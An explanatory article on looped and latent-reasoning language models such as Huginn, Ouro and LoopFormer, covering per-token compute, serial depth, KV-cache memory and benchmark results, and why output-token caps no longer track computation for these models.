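# Hidden computation in looped and latent-reasoning language models, and what it does to output-token caps

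## What an output-token cap limits in an ordinary language model

An output-token cap limits how much text a language model may produce on a task, measured in tokens, each a short word or a piece of one. For OpenAI's models, a token averages about three quarters of a word, according to Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*. Developers set caps mostly to control cost. A cap can also stand in for a limit on how much the model may compute before it answers, because an ordinary language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token. Several newer designs weaken that link by letting a model compute more without writing more. They drew wide attention in September 2026, when *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) discussed rumours about the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the technique of recurrent depth, which runs the same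 part of a network several times.

Many current models write a long chain of thought, meaning reasoning in the form of tokens, before they answer, and the user often never sees it. OpenAI's guide for developers describes a setting named max_output_tokens that limits the total of hidden reasoning, visible answer and some invisible formatting tokens. Reasoning alone can take from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, and a model that hits the cap partway through can stop before it has produced any visible text. OpenAI bills the hidden tokens as output. In *Why was max_tokens changed to max_completion_tokens?*, an OpenAI employee posting as Atty explained that the older limit described both the tokens the model generated and the tokens the customer received. The two numbers began to differ with the o1 models, which generate more tokens than they return. OpenAI applied the new limit to the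 tokens the model generates, which is the number that bears on computation.

### How a transformer produces a token

Almost all of these models are transformers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard kind. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of L layers. The layers have the same layout, but each has its own parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights).

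Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part brings in information from earlier in the text. It compares the current token's "query" vector with the "key" vectors of that token and every earlier one, turns the match scores into proportions, and adds up the corresponding "value" vectors in those proportions. The feed-forward part then transforms the result for the current token alone. After the last layer, an output step converts the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the system picks one. A forward pass is a single run from the input to a prediction of the next token.

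After choosing a token, the system appends it to the text and runs the network again to produce the next one. To avoid recomputing the entire text each time, it stores the keys and values of earlier positions in a KV cache, which the network reads when it processes a new token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) divides the process into two stages. During prefill, the network processes all the prompt tokens in parallel and fills the cache. During decoding, it produces output tokens one after another and adds each token's keys and values to the cache.

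### Work and serial depth

The amount a model computes can be measured as work or as depth. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses both measures, which are standard in parallel computing. Work is the total number of operations. Depth, or serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. It sets a minimum running time, however many processors are available. For example, adding up 1,000 numbers always takes 999 additions. The depth is 999 if the numbers are added one at a time, but only 10 if they are added in pairs, then the pairs are added in pairs, and so on.

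By the usual estimate, a transformer with P parameters performs about 2P operations per token in a forward pass, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives this figure, plus a smaller term for attention over the context. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, P is the number of active parameters.

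Take Meta's Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion parameters in 80 layers. One token costs about 2 × 70 billion = 140 billion operations, and its vector passes through 80 layers in sequence. Leaving attention over the context aside, and counting serial depth in layers, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Task | Work (operations) | Serial depth (layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Read a 500-token prompt | 70 trillion | 80 |
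| Write 500 tokens | 70 trillion | 40,000 |
| Write 1,000 tokens | 140 trillion | 80,000 |

Reading a given number of tokens takes as much work as writing them. The depth differs by a factor of 500, because the network can process the prompt's tokens in parallel but must write output tokens one at a time. For written tokens, work and depth both grow in proportion to the number of tokens. Writing T tokens with a model of P parameters and L layers takes about 2PT operations and allows a serial chain of about T × L layers.

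These figures are rough. Besta and colleagues count several steps per layer, a number that grows with the logarithm of the vector's width and of the context length. That number barely changes from one token to the next, so the total number of steps stays roughly proportional to the number of tokens. The estimate of work is rougher. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) counted the training operations of three Llama 2 models part by part and got totals 12 to 20 percent above the parameter-only formula.

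Long contexts cause larger errors in the formula. Kaplan and colleagues could drop the attention term because their contexts were only 1,024 tokens long. Besta and colleagues' count for decoding with a KV cache adds about 4 × L × n × d operations for a token with n tokens before it, where d is the width of the vector. In a model of Llama 2 70B's shape (d = 8,192), that term would match the whole parameter term at a context of about 53,000 tokens, far beyond what that model was built for but routine for current ones. So late tokens in a long run take more computation than early ones. Anyone who knows the model's shape and the length of the text can correct for this, so the token count is still usable.

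With speculative decoding, which most large providers probably use, one forward pass of the main model can produce several tokens. A small draft model guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that good implementations roughly triple decoding throughput. Every accepted token still goes through all L of the main model's layers. Correct guesses reduce the number of sequential passes, so T × L remains a ceiling on depth. The main model does extra work only on guesses it rejects.

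### Why the token count could stand in for computation

Within one model, a cap of T output tokens also limits how many operations the model can perform while writing them, and it limits the longest serial chain of computation to T × L layers. Researchers routinely convert tokens to operations. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025) used a hardware-neutral measure of computation, multiplying twice the parameter count by the total number of tokens processed, including the prompt, and called this "the standard accounting". Epoch AI used the same method to estimate that ChatGPT performs 100 trillion operations for 500 tokens, assuming 100 billion active parameters.

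The limit on depth is the more interesting of the two, because it bears on which problems a model can solve at all. Some problems split into parts that many processors can handle at once. Others seem to need one step after another. Li and colleagues worked out what this means for transformers. Without a chain of thought, the number of serial steps cannot exceed what the fixed stack of layers provides. With T written steps it rises to about T, and they proved that a transformer of constant depth, with vectors whose length grows only logarithmically with the input, can then solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of T gates can solve. (A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT operations, the standard abstract model for this kind of question.)

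They also trained small transformers on four tasks. Modular addition is easy to do in parallel, and a shallow network can manage it. Theorists conjecture that the other three tasks, which are composing permutations, repeatedly squaring a number and evaluating a circuit, are serial. On these three, transformers that answered directly had to be very deep or failed, while those that used a chain of thought succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold.

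The length of the chain also matters. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) found that a chain adds little power if it grows only with the logarithm of the input length, but adds substantial power on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the input length. These results describe what some setting of the weights could compute, not what training will find. Still, they give a reason to expect that a tight enough token cap will put some problems out of reach if the model can't continue the chain elsewhere.

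In a transformer, later layers can pass information back to earlier ones only through the tokens that the model writes. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) make this the centre of their argument in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. The KV cache holds rich internal vectors from every earlier position, but it carries information only upward. What layer 40 computed at an earlier token can feed layer 41 and higher at a later one, but not layer 3. The bottom layer at each new position therefore starts only from tokens, and each token carries little information. The vocabulary in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments had 50,257 entries, so one token could carry less than 16 bits. A serial chain of 40,000 layers through 500 tokens is therefore much more constrained than a network 40,000 layers deep, and T × L (tokens times layers) is best read as an upper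 bound.

Even in an ordinary model, an output-token cap does not limit the computation spent on the prompt. Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens per second the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could deliver from a model like Kimi K2.6, a large open model. The estimate was 20 billion with 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, and 500 million with 128,000 input tokens for the same output. An output cap therefore does little to limit total computation unless the input is also limited. Long prompts add almost nothing to serial depth, however, because the network reads them in parallel.

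When a system writes several drafts in parallel, the total token count overstates how long a chain of reasoning it could have followed. Five drafts of 1,000 tokens each take as much computation as 5,000 tokens, but their serial depth is only that of 1,000 tokens.

### Three assumptions behind the proxy

All of this holds only if the network has the same fixed depth for every token, the provider counts every position at which the network computes after the prompt, and the model outputs every reasoning step as a token.

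For most of the history of language models, each token has passed through each layer once, and the number of layers has stayed fixed after training. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that the serial computation open-weight models can do between written tokens mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. A looped transformer instead runs the same block of layers several times within one forward pass, so a token can receive more depth from the same parameters.

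Counting every position is a convention that the architecture does not enforce. According to its guide, OpenAI follows this convention closely. It counts hidden reasoning, and in "pro" mode, where the system does more work to reach one answer, it adds up that work and bills it as tokens. Another provider could count differently, and an output cap does not cover positions in the prompt. Pause tokens, or filler tokens, have no content, but the network computes at each of them before it answers, and they may be left out of the output count.

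Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a model that can continue a long chain of reasoning only by emitting a token and reading it back, so it has to write every step down. A model that uses latent chain of thought can instead feed internal vectors straight back into the network as its next input, without turning them into text.

The same output-token cap has never allowed equal amounts of computation on models of different sizes. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* counts nearly 11 times as many operations per token for Llama 2 70B as for Llama 2 7B, and each token passes through 80 layers in the larger model and 32 in the smaller. Total parameter counts can also mislead. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion per token, according to Epoch AI, so each token takes about a tenth of the computation of a token from the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

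But those differences were fixed for each model once training ended, so a single conversion factor per model, with a correction for context, was enough to turn tokens into operations. The newer designs can vary the amount of computation per token with the same weights. Two runs of one looped model, with identical parameters, prompts and output token counts, can differ severalfold in both work and serial depth. Anyone who knows P, L and the input and output lengths can estimate how much computation an ordinary transformer used for a response, but for a looped model they would also need the loop count for each token, which an API's token count does not include.

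## Looped transformers: reusing layers to compute more per token

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) introduced the looped transformer a year after the original transformer appeared. The network applied one block of weights repeatedly, and each pass revised the vectors at every position in parallel. Computation per token therefore depended on the number of passes, which could vary, instead of on a fixed stack of layers.

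They also tested a halting rule that let each position stop after a different number of passes. On bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks about short stories, positions averaged 2.3 passes when the answer depended on one fact in the story and 3.8 when it depended on three. With 10,000 training examples per task, the average error was 0.21 percent, compared with 15.2 percent for a standard transformer, although the standard model overfitted at every size they tried. Later versions mostly kept the shared weights and dropped the halting rule, according to *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026).

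In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) introduced Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. Its user can choose the number of loops at run time.

### How Huginn computes a token

Huginn has only eight layers with separate weights. Two run before the loop, four make up the loop and two run after it. To predict the next token, the model goes through these steps:

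1. The two opening layers turn the current token into a vector *e* of 5,280 numbers, drawing on earlier text through attention.
2. The system fills a second vector of the same size, the state, with random numbers.
3. A learned matrix merges the state with *e*, and the four shared layers transform the result into a new state.
4. Step 3 repeats until it has run *r* times, where *r* is the loop count. Each repeat starts from the latest state and receives the same *e* again.
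5. The two closing layers turn the final state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

Geiping and colleagues compare the loop to gradient descent, a method that improves a guess in small steps and needs the original data at every step. They argue that the loop would be unstable if *e* entered only at the start. The random starting state also helps stability. When they started the loop from several random states, the model followed similar paths each time.

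Training made the depth adjustable. For each small batch of text, the team drew a random loop count from a distribution with an average of 32, in which most values were lower and a long tail was higher. The training signal came from the prediction after the last pass, so the shared block had to produce a usable state after varying numbers of passes. To save memory, the team sent the signal back through only the last eight passes.

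Two earlier attempts failed. In one, repeated passes mixed the positions together until the model held nearly the same vector for every token. In the other, training looked healthy, but the model predicted equally well with 1 loop and with 32 because it had learned to ignore the incoming state. A high loop count alone is therefore weak evidence of useful hidden computation. The third run used a different arrangement of normalisation steps and a lower learning rate, and its predictions improved with more loops.

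### What each loop adds to the cost of a token

The estimate of two operations per parameter per token needs adjusting for a looped model, because some parameters take part once and the rest take part on every pass. If F is the number of parameters outside the loop, S the number in the shared block and r the loop count, then:

- work per token ≈ 2 × (F + r × S) operations
- layers per token = layers outside the loop + r × layers in the shared block

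Huginn has about 1.5 billion parameters in its opening and closing layers (four in total), 1.5 billion in the four layers of its shared block, and 0.5 billion in the table that maps tokens to vectors. The model uses that table again at the end to turn the final vector into token probabilities, so the table belongs with the fixed part. F is therefore about 2 billion and S about 1.5 billion.

| Loop count | Parameters applied per token | Operations per token | Layers in sequence |
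|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 billion | 7 billion | 8 |
| 4 | 8 billion | 16 billion | 20 |
| 8 | 14 billion | 28 billion | 36 |
| 16 | 26 billion | 52 billion | 68 |
| 32 | 50 billion | 100 billion | 132 |
| 64 | 98 billion | 196 billion | 260 |

The paper's abstract describes gains "up to a computation load equivalent to 50 billion parameters". That figure comes from the row for 32 loops, where Huginn uses 2 billion parameters once and 1.5 billion parameters 32 times, and 2 + 48 = 50. The figure describes the amount of computation. Huginn still stores only 3.5 billion parameters, and the arithmetic doesn't imply that it performs as well as an ordinary model with 50 billion. The abstract that Geiping and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, omits the comparison.

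At 32 loops, Huginn performs 100 billion operations per token, compared with 140 billion for Llama 2 70B, which has 20 times as many parameters. Huginn also runs each token through 132 layers in sequence, while Llama 2 70B has 80.

Suppose a cap allows Huginn 500 output tokens. With one loop per token, the model can perform about 3.5 trillion operations in a serial chain of at most 4,000 layers. With 32 loops, it can perform 50 trillion operations under the same cap, and the chain can reach 66,000 layers. The loops also run on every prompt token, so the computation for the prompt grows by the same factor, but with 32 loops the whole prompt adds only 132 layers to the chain.

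### What the extra loops bought

The team trained Huginn on 795 billion tokens of public text, much of it code and mathematics, using up to 4,096 AMD processors on the Frontier supercomputer. They had enough computing time for only one large run and describe the result as a proof of concept. They then tested the model at different loop counts on multiple-choice benchmarks. ARC and SciQ contain science questions, HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, and MMLU covers exam questions in many subjects. Guessing would score 25 percent on each.

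| Loop count | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9 | 24.1 | 29.3 | 23.6 | 47.1 |
| 4 | 57.2 | 23.0 | 36.1 | 23.3 | 84.8 |
| 8 | 66.1 | 32.5 | 45.1 | 24.9 | 91.5 |
| 16 | 68.4 | 34.4 | 48.7 | 29.2 | 93.6 |
| 32 | 69.9 | 38.2 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 93.5 |

The number of loops at which gains flatten varies by benchmark. Scores on SciQ, which mostly tests recall, barely change after 8 loops, and ARC-Easy gains only 1.5 points between 16 and 32. On ARC-Challenge, gains flatten at 8 to 12 loops without worked examples in the prompt, at about 20 with one example, and at 32 with 25 to 50 examples. It is less clear where HellaSwag flattens, because Geiping and colleagues describe it as close to its peak after 8 loops, but their main results show it rising by 20 points between 8 and 32.

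Going from 32 to 64 loops doubles the computation per token, but it made little difference to general conversation. The score on MT-Bench, which grades chat answers, went from 5.66 to 5.69, with a standard error of about 0.39. However, the model needed more than 16 loops to add two-digit and three-digit numbers with any consistency.

To test whether looping improved Huginn's results, the team trained a second model with the same layers and data but only one pass through the shared block. After 180 billion training tokens each, the looped model scored 9.0 percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, and the single-pass model scored 1.8 percent. The gap was narrower on SciQ, at 80.6 against 73.2 percent. As training continued to the full 795 billion tokens, the looped model's ARC-Easy score rose from 53.6 to 69.9 percent at 32 loops but stayed near 34 percent at one loop, so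 the gains from further training appeared only when the model looped. The looped model also used about 14 times as much computation per token as the single-pass model. The experiment therefore shows that looping can use extra computation to improve accuracy, but not whether a larger ordinary model would have used the same computation better.

Comparisons with ordinary models suggest that it might. OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, uses about 14 billion operations per token. Huginn at 32 loops uses seven times as many and scored about the same overall, slightly higher on ARC-Easy and MMLU but lower on HellaSwag (65.2 against 75.5). OLMo-7B was trained on three times as many tokens. But each of Huginn's training tokens took much more computation, close to what a 32-billion-parameter model would need by the team's estimate, so Huginn probably took more computation to train. OLMo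 2, a later model the same size as OLMo-7B, was trained on 4 trillion tokens that were more carefully chosen, and scored 60.6 on MMLU to Huginn's 31.4.

Huginn did better on mathematics and code. With written reasoning, it scored 34.8 percent on GSM8K, compared with 6.1 percent for the original OLMo-7B and 3.3 percent for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it scored 23.2 percent, compared with 10.4 percent for OLMo 2. Some of this presumably comes from the training data, which leaned toward those subjects, but the team lacked the computing time to test other mixtures.

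### Time, energy and memory

Token counts don't measure how looping affects speed or energy use. The loops must run one after another, even with extra processors, so at 32 loops each token passes through 132 layers instead of 8, which slows text generation. *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals* (2026) warns that the extra computation per token may raise energy use at scale.

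Each loop also repeats the attention over earlier text. By Besta and colleagues' formula, this adds about 11 billion operations per token for Huginn at 32 loops once the text reaches 4,096 tokens, the length of its training sequences. The parameter-based estimate of 100 billion leaves these out.

Memory can be the larger problem. In the basic looped design, every pass writes its own keys and values, because a layer on pass 3 reads what it wrote for earlier tokens on pass 3. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026) gives the size of the KV cache as layers × loops × stored tokens.

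*LoopKV* (2026) calculates the memory needed for keys and values in Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs 24 layers four times. For each token, every layer stores 2,048 numbers for the keys and 2,048 for the values on each pass. At two bytes per number, that comes to 768 KiB per token, compared with 192 KiB for a single pass. A text of 100,000 tokens would fill about 79 gigabytes, while the model's weights take up less than 3 gigabytes.

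Designers can limit this growth by restricting how many tokens the looped layers read or by sharing cache entries across loops. Dory-4B, a looped model from NVIDIA, runs 20 of its attention layers four times and another 16 once, but 15 of the 20 looped layers read only a window of recent tokens. *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache* (2026) reports serving tests of a design that keeps one cache for all loops and also merges entries across layers. The design needed 36.8 times less cache memory than keeping separate entries for every layer and loop, and it produced 3.1 to 16.5 times as much text in the same time. Sharing across eight loops accounted for a factor of 5.2 in the memory saving.

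Geiping and colleagues list lower memory use as an advantage of looping compared with long written reasoning. That advantage mostly disappears if each pass has its own cache, because the model then stores one set of entries every time it applies a layer to a token, whether it is repeating the layer or processing a new token. One Huginn token at 32 loops fills 132 sets, about as many as an eight-layer model without loops would fill by writing 16 tokens. The memory saving therefore depends on sharing cache entries between passes. Huginn's MT-Bench score did not fall when the team kept only four passes' worth of entries per token.

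### More layers, more loops or more tokens

An ordinary network could match Huginn's depth with 132 different layers. At Huginn's width, these would have about 50 billion parameters and take roughly 100 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each, compared with 7 for Huginn. The operations per token would be about the same, but each of the 132 layers could store different facts and learn a different transformation, while Huginn applies the same four layers 32 times. Counting repeated uses, a looped model applies more parameters to each token than it stores, whereas a mixture-of-experts model applies fewer. Geiping and colleagues expect the two designs to complement each other, with experts storing knowledge and loops reasoning over it.

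How much a network loses by repeating layers therefore depends on the task. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* cites a 2025 finding that on many synthetic reasoning problems, such as addition, a network of k layers looped L times nearly matches an ordinary network of k × L layers. Solving these problems benefits from repeating one procedure and requires few stored facts. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced the Ouro models, similarly attributes better manipulation of knowledge to looping.

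Geiping and colleagues looked for this pattern in Huginn with OpenBookQA, a science quiz. Putting a relevant fact in front of each question raised Huginn's score from 38.2 to 49.2, which they took to mean that the model is better at reasoning than at recalling facts. The evidence is thin, because Pythia-12b's score rose by more, from 35.4 to 48.0, and that model has no loop.

Writing more tokens is the other way to get more computation out of a fixed set of weights, and it gives a similar serial depth for the same number of operations. Huginn uses 100 billion operations on one token at 32 loops, enough to write about 14 tokens at one loop. Those 14 tokens would form a serial chain of about 112 layers, compared with 132 for the one token at 32 loops. But a written token passes at most 16 bits back to the bottom layer, whereas a loop passes the entire state of 5,280 numbers back to the bottom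 of the shared block. The 14 written tokens would also all count toward an output-token cap, while the 32 loops count as a single token.

Even with this wider channel, loops did not replace written reasoning in Huginn. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested the model on GSM8K with an instruction not to write out its working. Accuracy rose from 3.1 percent at 4 loops to 4.9 percent at 32, then levelled off. When the model could write out its steps, it reached 24.9 or 38.1 percent, depending on how strictly the scoring read the final answer. Attempts to decode the states between loops found little sign of step-by-step reasoning, though the method could have missed it.

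Huginn also solved almost no GSM8K problems when it wrote out its steps but used only one loop. Its training rarely used so few loops, which may explain the failure. Newer training methods may make looping more competitive with written reasoning. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that a looped model with 3 billion parameters matched written reasoning in less time after training that directly supervised its internal states.

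### Adding a loop to a model that already exists

Several methods convert an ordinary model into a looped one, so developers don't have to train one from scratch. All of them have to deal with layers that were trained to run only once. The simplest approach, feeding the output of some layers back into them, tends to make predictions worse with each pass.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LoopUS*, split a trained model in three by measuring how much its vectors change from layer to layer. The early layers and the last few change them quickly and the middle layers change them slowly, so the team looped only the middle. After each pass, a small added gate mixes the block's output with the previous state, which keeps any one pass from moving the state too far. The team then trained the converted model on 3 billion tokens, very few by pretraining standards, and added a component that predicts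 when further passes will stop helping.

In one example, a converted version of Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, had to complete "32 * 64 =". The correct next token had a probability of almost zero before the loop, 82 percent after one pass and about 90 percent after four. Across seven multiple-choice benchmarks, average accuracy rose by 1.6 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 1.8 for Qwen3-4B and 2.2 for Qwen3-8B, with a similar gain for Microsoft's Phi-4. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 31.6 to 37.0 on OpenBookQA but fell from 72.8 to 71.5 on MMLU, which fits the idea that loops help more with reasoning than with recall. The baselines are the untouched original models, so some of the improvement may come from the converted models' extra training on educational web text rather than from the loop.

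Most of the benefit came in the first few passes. With a limit of 8 passes, the Qwen3-4B version stopped after 3.39 on average and scored close to its best. It stayed stable at 40, 80 and 100 passes, beyond the 20 used in training, but the extra passes helped little.

Other conversions show similarly modest gains. *Closing the Loop* (2026) ran all the layers of Qwen3-1.7B three times, roughly tripling the computation per token. In the unmodified model, the second and third passes predicted text slightly worse than the first. They became slightly better once the model received its original input again on each pass, as Huginn does. The conversion took less than 1 percent of the computation used to pretrain the model. In *UpLoop*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) looped individual layers of Qwen3-4B instead of a whole block and reported a 6.17 percent improvement in average accuracy over 20 benchmarks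 at three loops. They say earlier looped models commonly levelled off at two loops.

A loop doesn't require further training. In *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) looped the middle layers of finished models without changing their weights. Plain repetition usually hurt performance, but taking several smaller steps in place of one large one raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score by 2.64 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. An operator who does this increases the computation behind each output token without changing the model's parameter count or how its output tokens are counted.

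## Setting the number of loops at run time, and what extra loops buy

A designer can set the same number of loops for every token before training. Alternatively, an operator can choose the number for each request, as Huginn's users can, or a halting rule inside the model can set it separately for each token. An outsider can use a single factor to convert tokens to operations only if the number is fixed.

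Ouro, the model family from *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, uses both a halting rule and an operator's setting to determine the number of loops, up to a maximum of four. Unlike Huginn, Ouro loops its whole stack of layers (24 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 48 in the 2.6-billion-parameter one), so the work per token grows almost in proportion to the number of loops.

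### Ouro's halting rule

After each loop, Ouro can predict the next token from its current state. A small added component, the exit gate, reads the same state and outputs the probability of stopping now, given that the token has not stopped earlier. Multiplying this by the probability that the token reaches this loop gives the overall probability of stopping here. Any remaining probability goes to the fourth loop.

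For example, suppose the gate outputs 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7 after the first three loops:

| Loop | Gate output | Probability of stopping here | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.315 | 0.865 |
| 4 | none (last loop) | 0.135 | 1 |

The token stops at the first loop where the running total reaches a threshold, q. This token gets two loops with q = 0.5, three with q = 0.8 and all four with q = 0.9. The same text and threshold always give the same count, because there is no random draw. The operator sets q after training, and can vary it by task or add a minimum and maximum number of loops. This lets the operator raise or lower the average computation per token without changing the weights, while the gate determines which tokens get more.

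During pretraining, the gate and the language model learned together. With a maximum of four loops, training minimised this quantity for every token:

loss = p₁ × ℓ₁ + p₂ × ℓ₂ + p₃ × ℓ₃ + p₄ × ℓ₄ − β × H

Here p₁ to p₄ are the probabilities of stopping at each loop, and ℓ₁ to ℓ₄ are the prediction errors after each loop (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the correct next token). H is the entropy of the stopping probabilities, which is highest when all four are equal. The weight β was 0.1 at first and 0.05 later.

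The entropy term keeps the gate from drifting toward always using the maximum number of loops. Later loops usually predict slightly better, so training shifts probability toward them. They then receive more of the training signal and improve further, which shifts still more probability to them. Rewarding entropy keeps the probabilities spread out enough to vary with the difficulty of the text.

In a second stage, the team froze the language model and trained only the gate. For each token, they measured how much the latest loop had reduced the prediction error. The gate learned to continue with a probability close to σ(50 × (I − 0.005)), where I is that improvement and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. An improvement of 0.1 gives a target of 99 percent. With no improvement the target is still 44 percent, and it never goes lower, because the formula treats a loop that made the prediction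 worse as if it had changed nothing. Even a perfectly trained gate would therefore stop only 56 percent of the time after a useless loop, and with q = 0.9 it would take three such loops to end the computation. The amount of computation saved depends heavily on where the operator sets the threshold.

The team tested the gate on MMLU with the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The fully trained gate scored 66 percent with an average of 2.5 loops per token, compared with about 67 percent for four loops on every token, so it used over a third fewer loops. The gate should also be compared with fixed settings that use fewer loops. The model scored 60.4 percent at two loops and 66.7 at three, so running half the questions at each would give about 63.6. The gate from pretraining alone scored about 64 percent at the same average, hardly better than that mix, and the second training stage added about two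 points. A simple rule with no learned part, which stops when the state changes by less than a set amount between loops, came within one or two points of the trained gate.

Stopping early can also save less computation than the skipped loops would have required. If each loop has its own cache, a token that stopped after two loops has no cache entry for a later token to read in its fourth loop. *ScaleRLT* (2026) examines this problem in Ouro, using a schedule that predicts most tokens after two loops and every fourth token after all four. The system still has to compute the missing loops for the tokens it predicted after two, but it can save time by doing this later in batches. The mixed schedule can also lower output quality.

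### Running Ouro past its trained loop count

Ouro's main results use four loops for every token. The 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 78.9 percent on GSM8K and 82.4 on MATH500, a set of harder maths problems, compared with 72.9 and 59.6 for Qwen3-4B. It scored lower on MMLU, at 67.4 against 73.2. Four passes through 1.4 billion parameters take about 40 percent more operations per token than one pass through 4 billion, so the smaller model saves memory but not computation. *Closing the Loop* notes that Ouro's comparisons are with published models trained on other data, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from looping.

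The team also forced the models to run for one to eight loops. The table gives MMLU scores for the base models and, for the "Thinking" versions, scores on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level science and maths problems. The Thinking versions were trained further on 8.3 million examples, mostly maths and code, to write out long solutions.

| Loops | MMLU, 1.4B | MMLU, 2.6B | OlympiadBench, 1.4B-Thinking | OlympiadBench, 2.6B-Thinking |
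|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 51.6 | 2.2 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 67.6 | 59.7 | 68.6 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 73.6 | 70.7 | 75.6 |
| 4 | 67.5 | 74.6 | 71.6 | 76.4 |
| 5 | 66.6 | 74.4 | 72.3 | 71.9 |
| 6 | 65.8 | 73.8 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| 7 | 65.3 | 72.9 | 69.0 | 57.6 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 72.2 | 66.8 | 39.3 |

Most of the gain came from the second loop, and the fourth added a point or less. Past four loops, MMLU scores fell by two or three points, while the larger Thinking model lost almost half its OlympiadBench score. Long written solutions are probably more fragile because a small error in one token's state can affect everything the model writes after it, whereas a multiple-choice question needs only one good prediction. But the models gave fewer harmful responses on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, as the loop count rose, even beyond four.

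The limit was four because training was unstable with more loops. The team began pretraining with eight, saw sudden spikes in the training loss, and cut the number to four. By then the model had already trained on 3 trillion tokens at eight loops, yet the finished model did worse at eight loops than at four. Over more than a trillion tokens of later training at four loops, it lost whatever ability it had gained at eight.

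### LoopFormer: training for many loop counts at once

Ouro's gate picks a loop count for each token. In *LoopFormer*, Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi (2026) instead let the user pick one count for the whole run, up to a maximum fixed in training. They argue that earlier looped models work well only at the loop count used in training, so in practice those models can't save computation by running fewer loops.

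The method gives each run a time scale from 0 to 1, so a run of eight loops takes steps of one eighth and a run of two loops takes steps of one half. On every loop, the shared block receives the current time and the step size, which adjust how strongly its layers change the state. The block can then learn to make larger changes when the run has fewer loops.

For each batch of text, training runs the model twice, once at the full loop count and once at a random shorter one with random step sizes. The loss has three parts:

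- the prediction error of the full run
- the prediction error of the short run, with a weight of 0.1
- the squared distance between the two final states, also with a weight of 0.1

The third part pulls the short run toward the result of the full run, which it treats as a fixed target.

One experiment compared a model that loops a block of three layers eight times with ordinary models, after training on 25 billion tokens. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The accuracy column shows the average accuracy on ten language tasks.

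| Model | Layers stored | Layers run per token | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | 24 | 9.49 | 45.3 |
| Ordinary | 12 | 12 | 9.98 | 44.9 |
| Plain loop | 3 | 24 | 10.91 | 42.9 |
| LoopFormer | 3 | 24 | 10.28 | 44.8 |

LoopFormer recovered much of the performance that a plain loop loses, but it still did slightly worse than an ordinary 12-layer model that uses half the computation per token. Its advantage is storing a quarter as many layers.

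Ciccone and colleagues also built a looped model with a simple early exit. Its perplexity was 11.66 after four loops and 11.60 after eight, so the last four loops contributed almost nothing. They traced this to the model's states becoming nearly identical from one loop to the next. LoopFormer's scores improved steadily as the loop budget grew, but its method covers only loop counts up to the trained maximum. An operator can use it to reduce the computation per token and then restore it, but can't be sure what happens above that maximum.

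### Why states go wrong at high loop counts

Repeating a block many times can magnify small problems. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, analysed this by splitting each pass into simpler parts:

new state = A × old state + B × input + the output of the transformer layers

If they leave out the last part, the behaviour depends on the spectral radius of the matrix A, which is its largest growth factor. With a factor of 1.1, the state grows 4.6 times over 16 loops. With a factor of 0.9, it shrinks to less than a fifth, but the input term enters again on every pass and keeps it from shrinking to zero.

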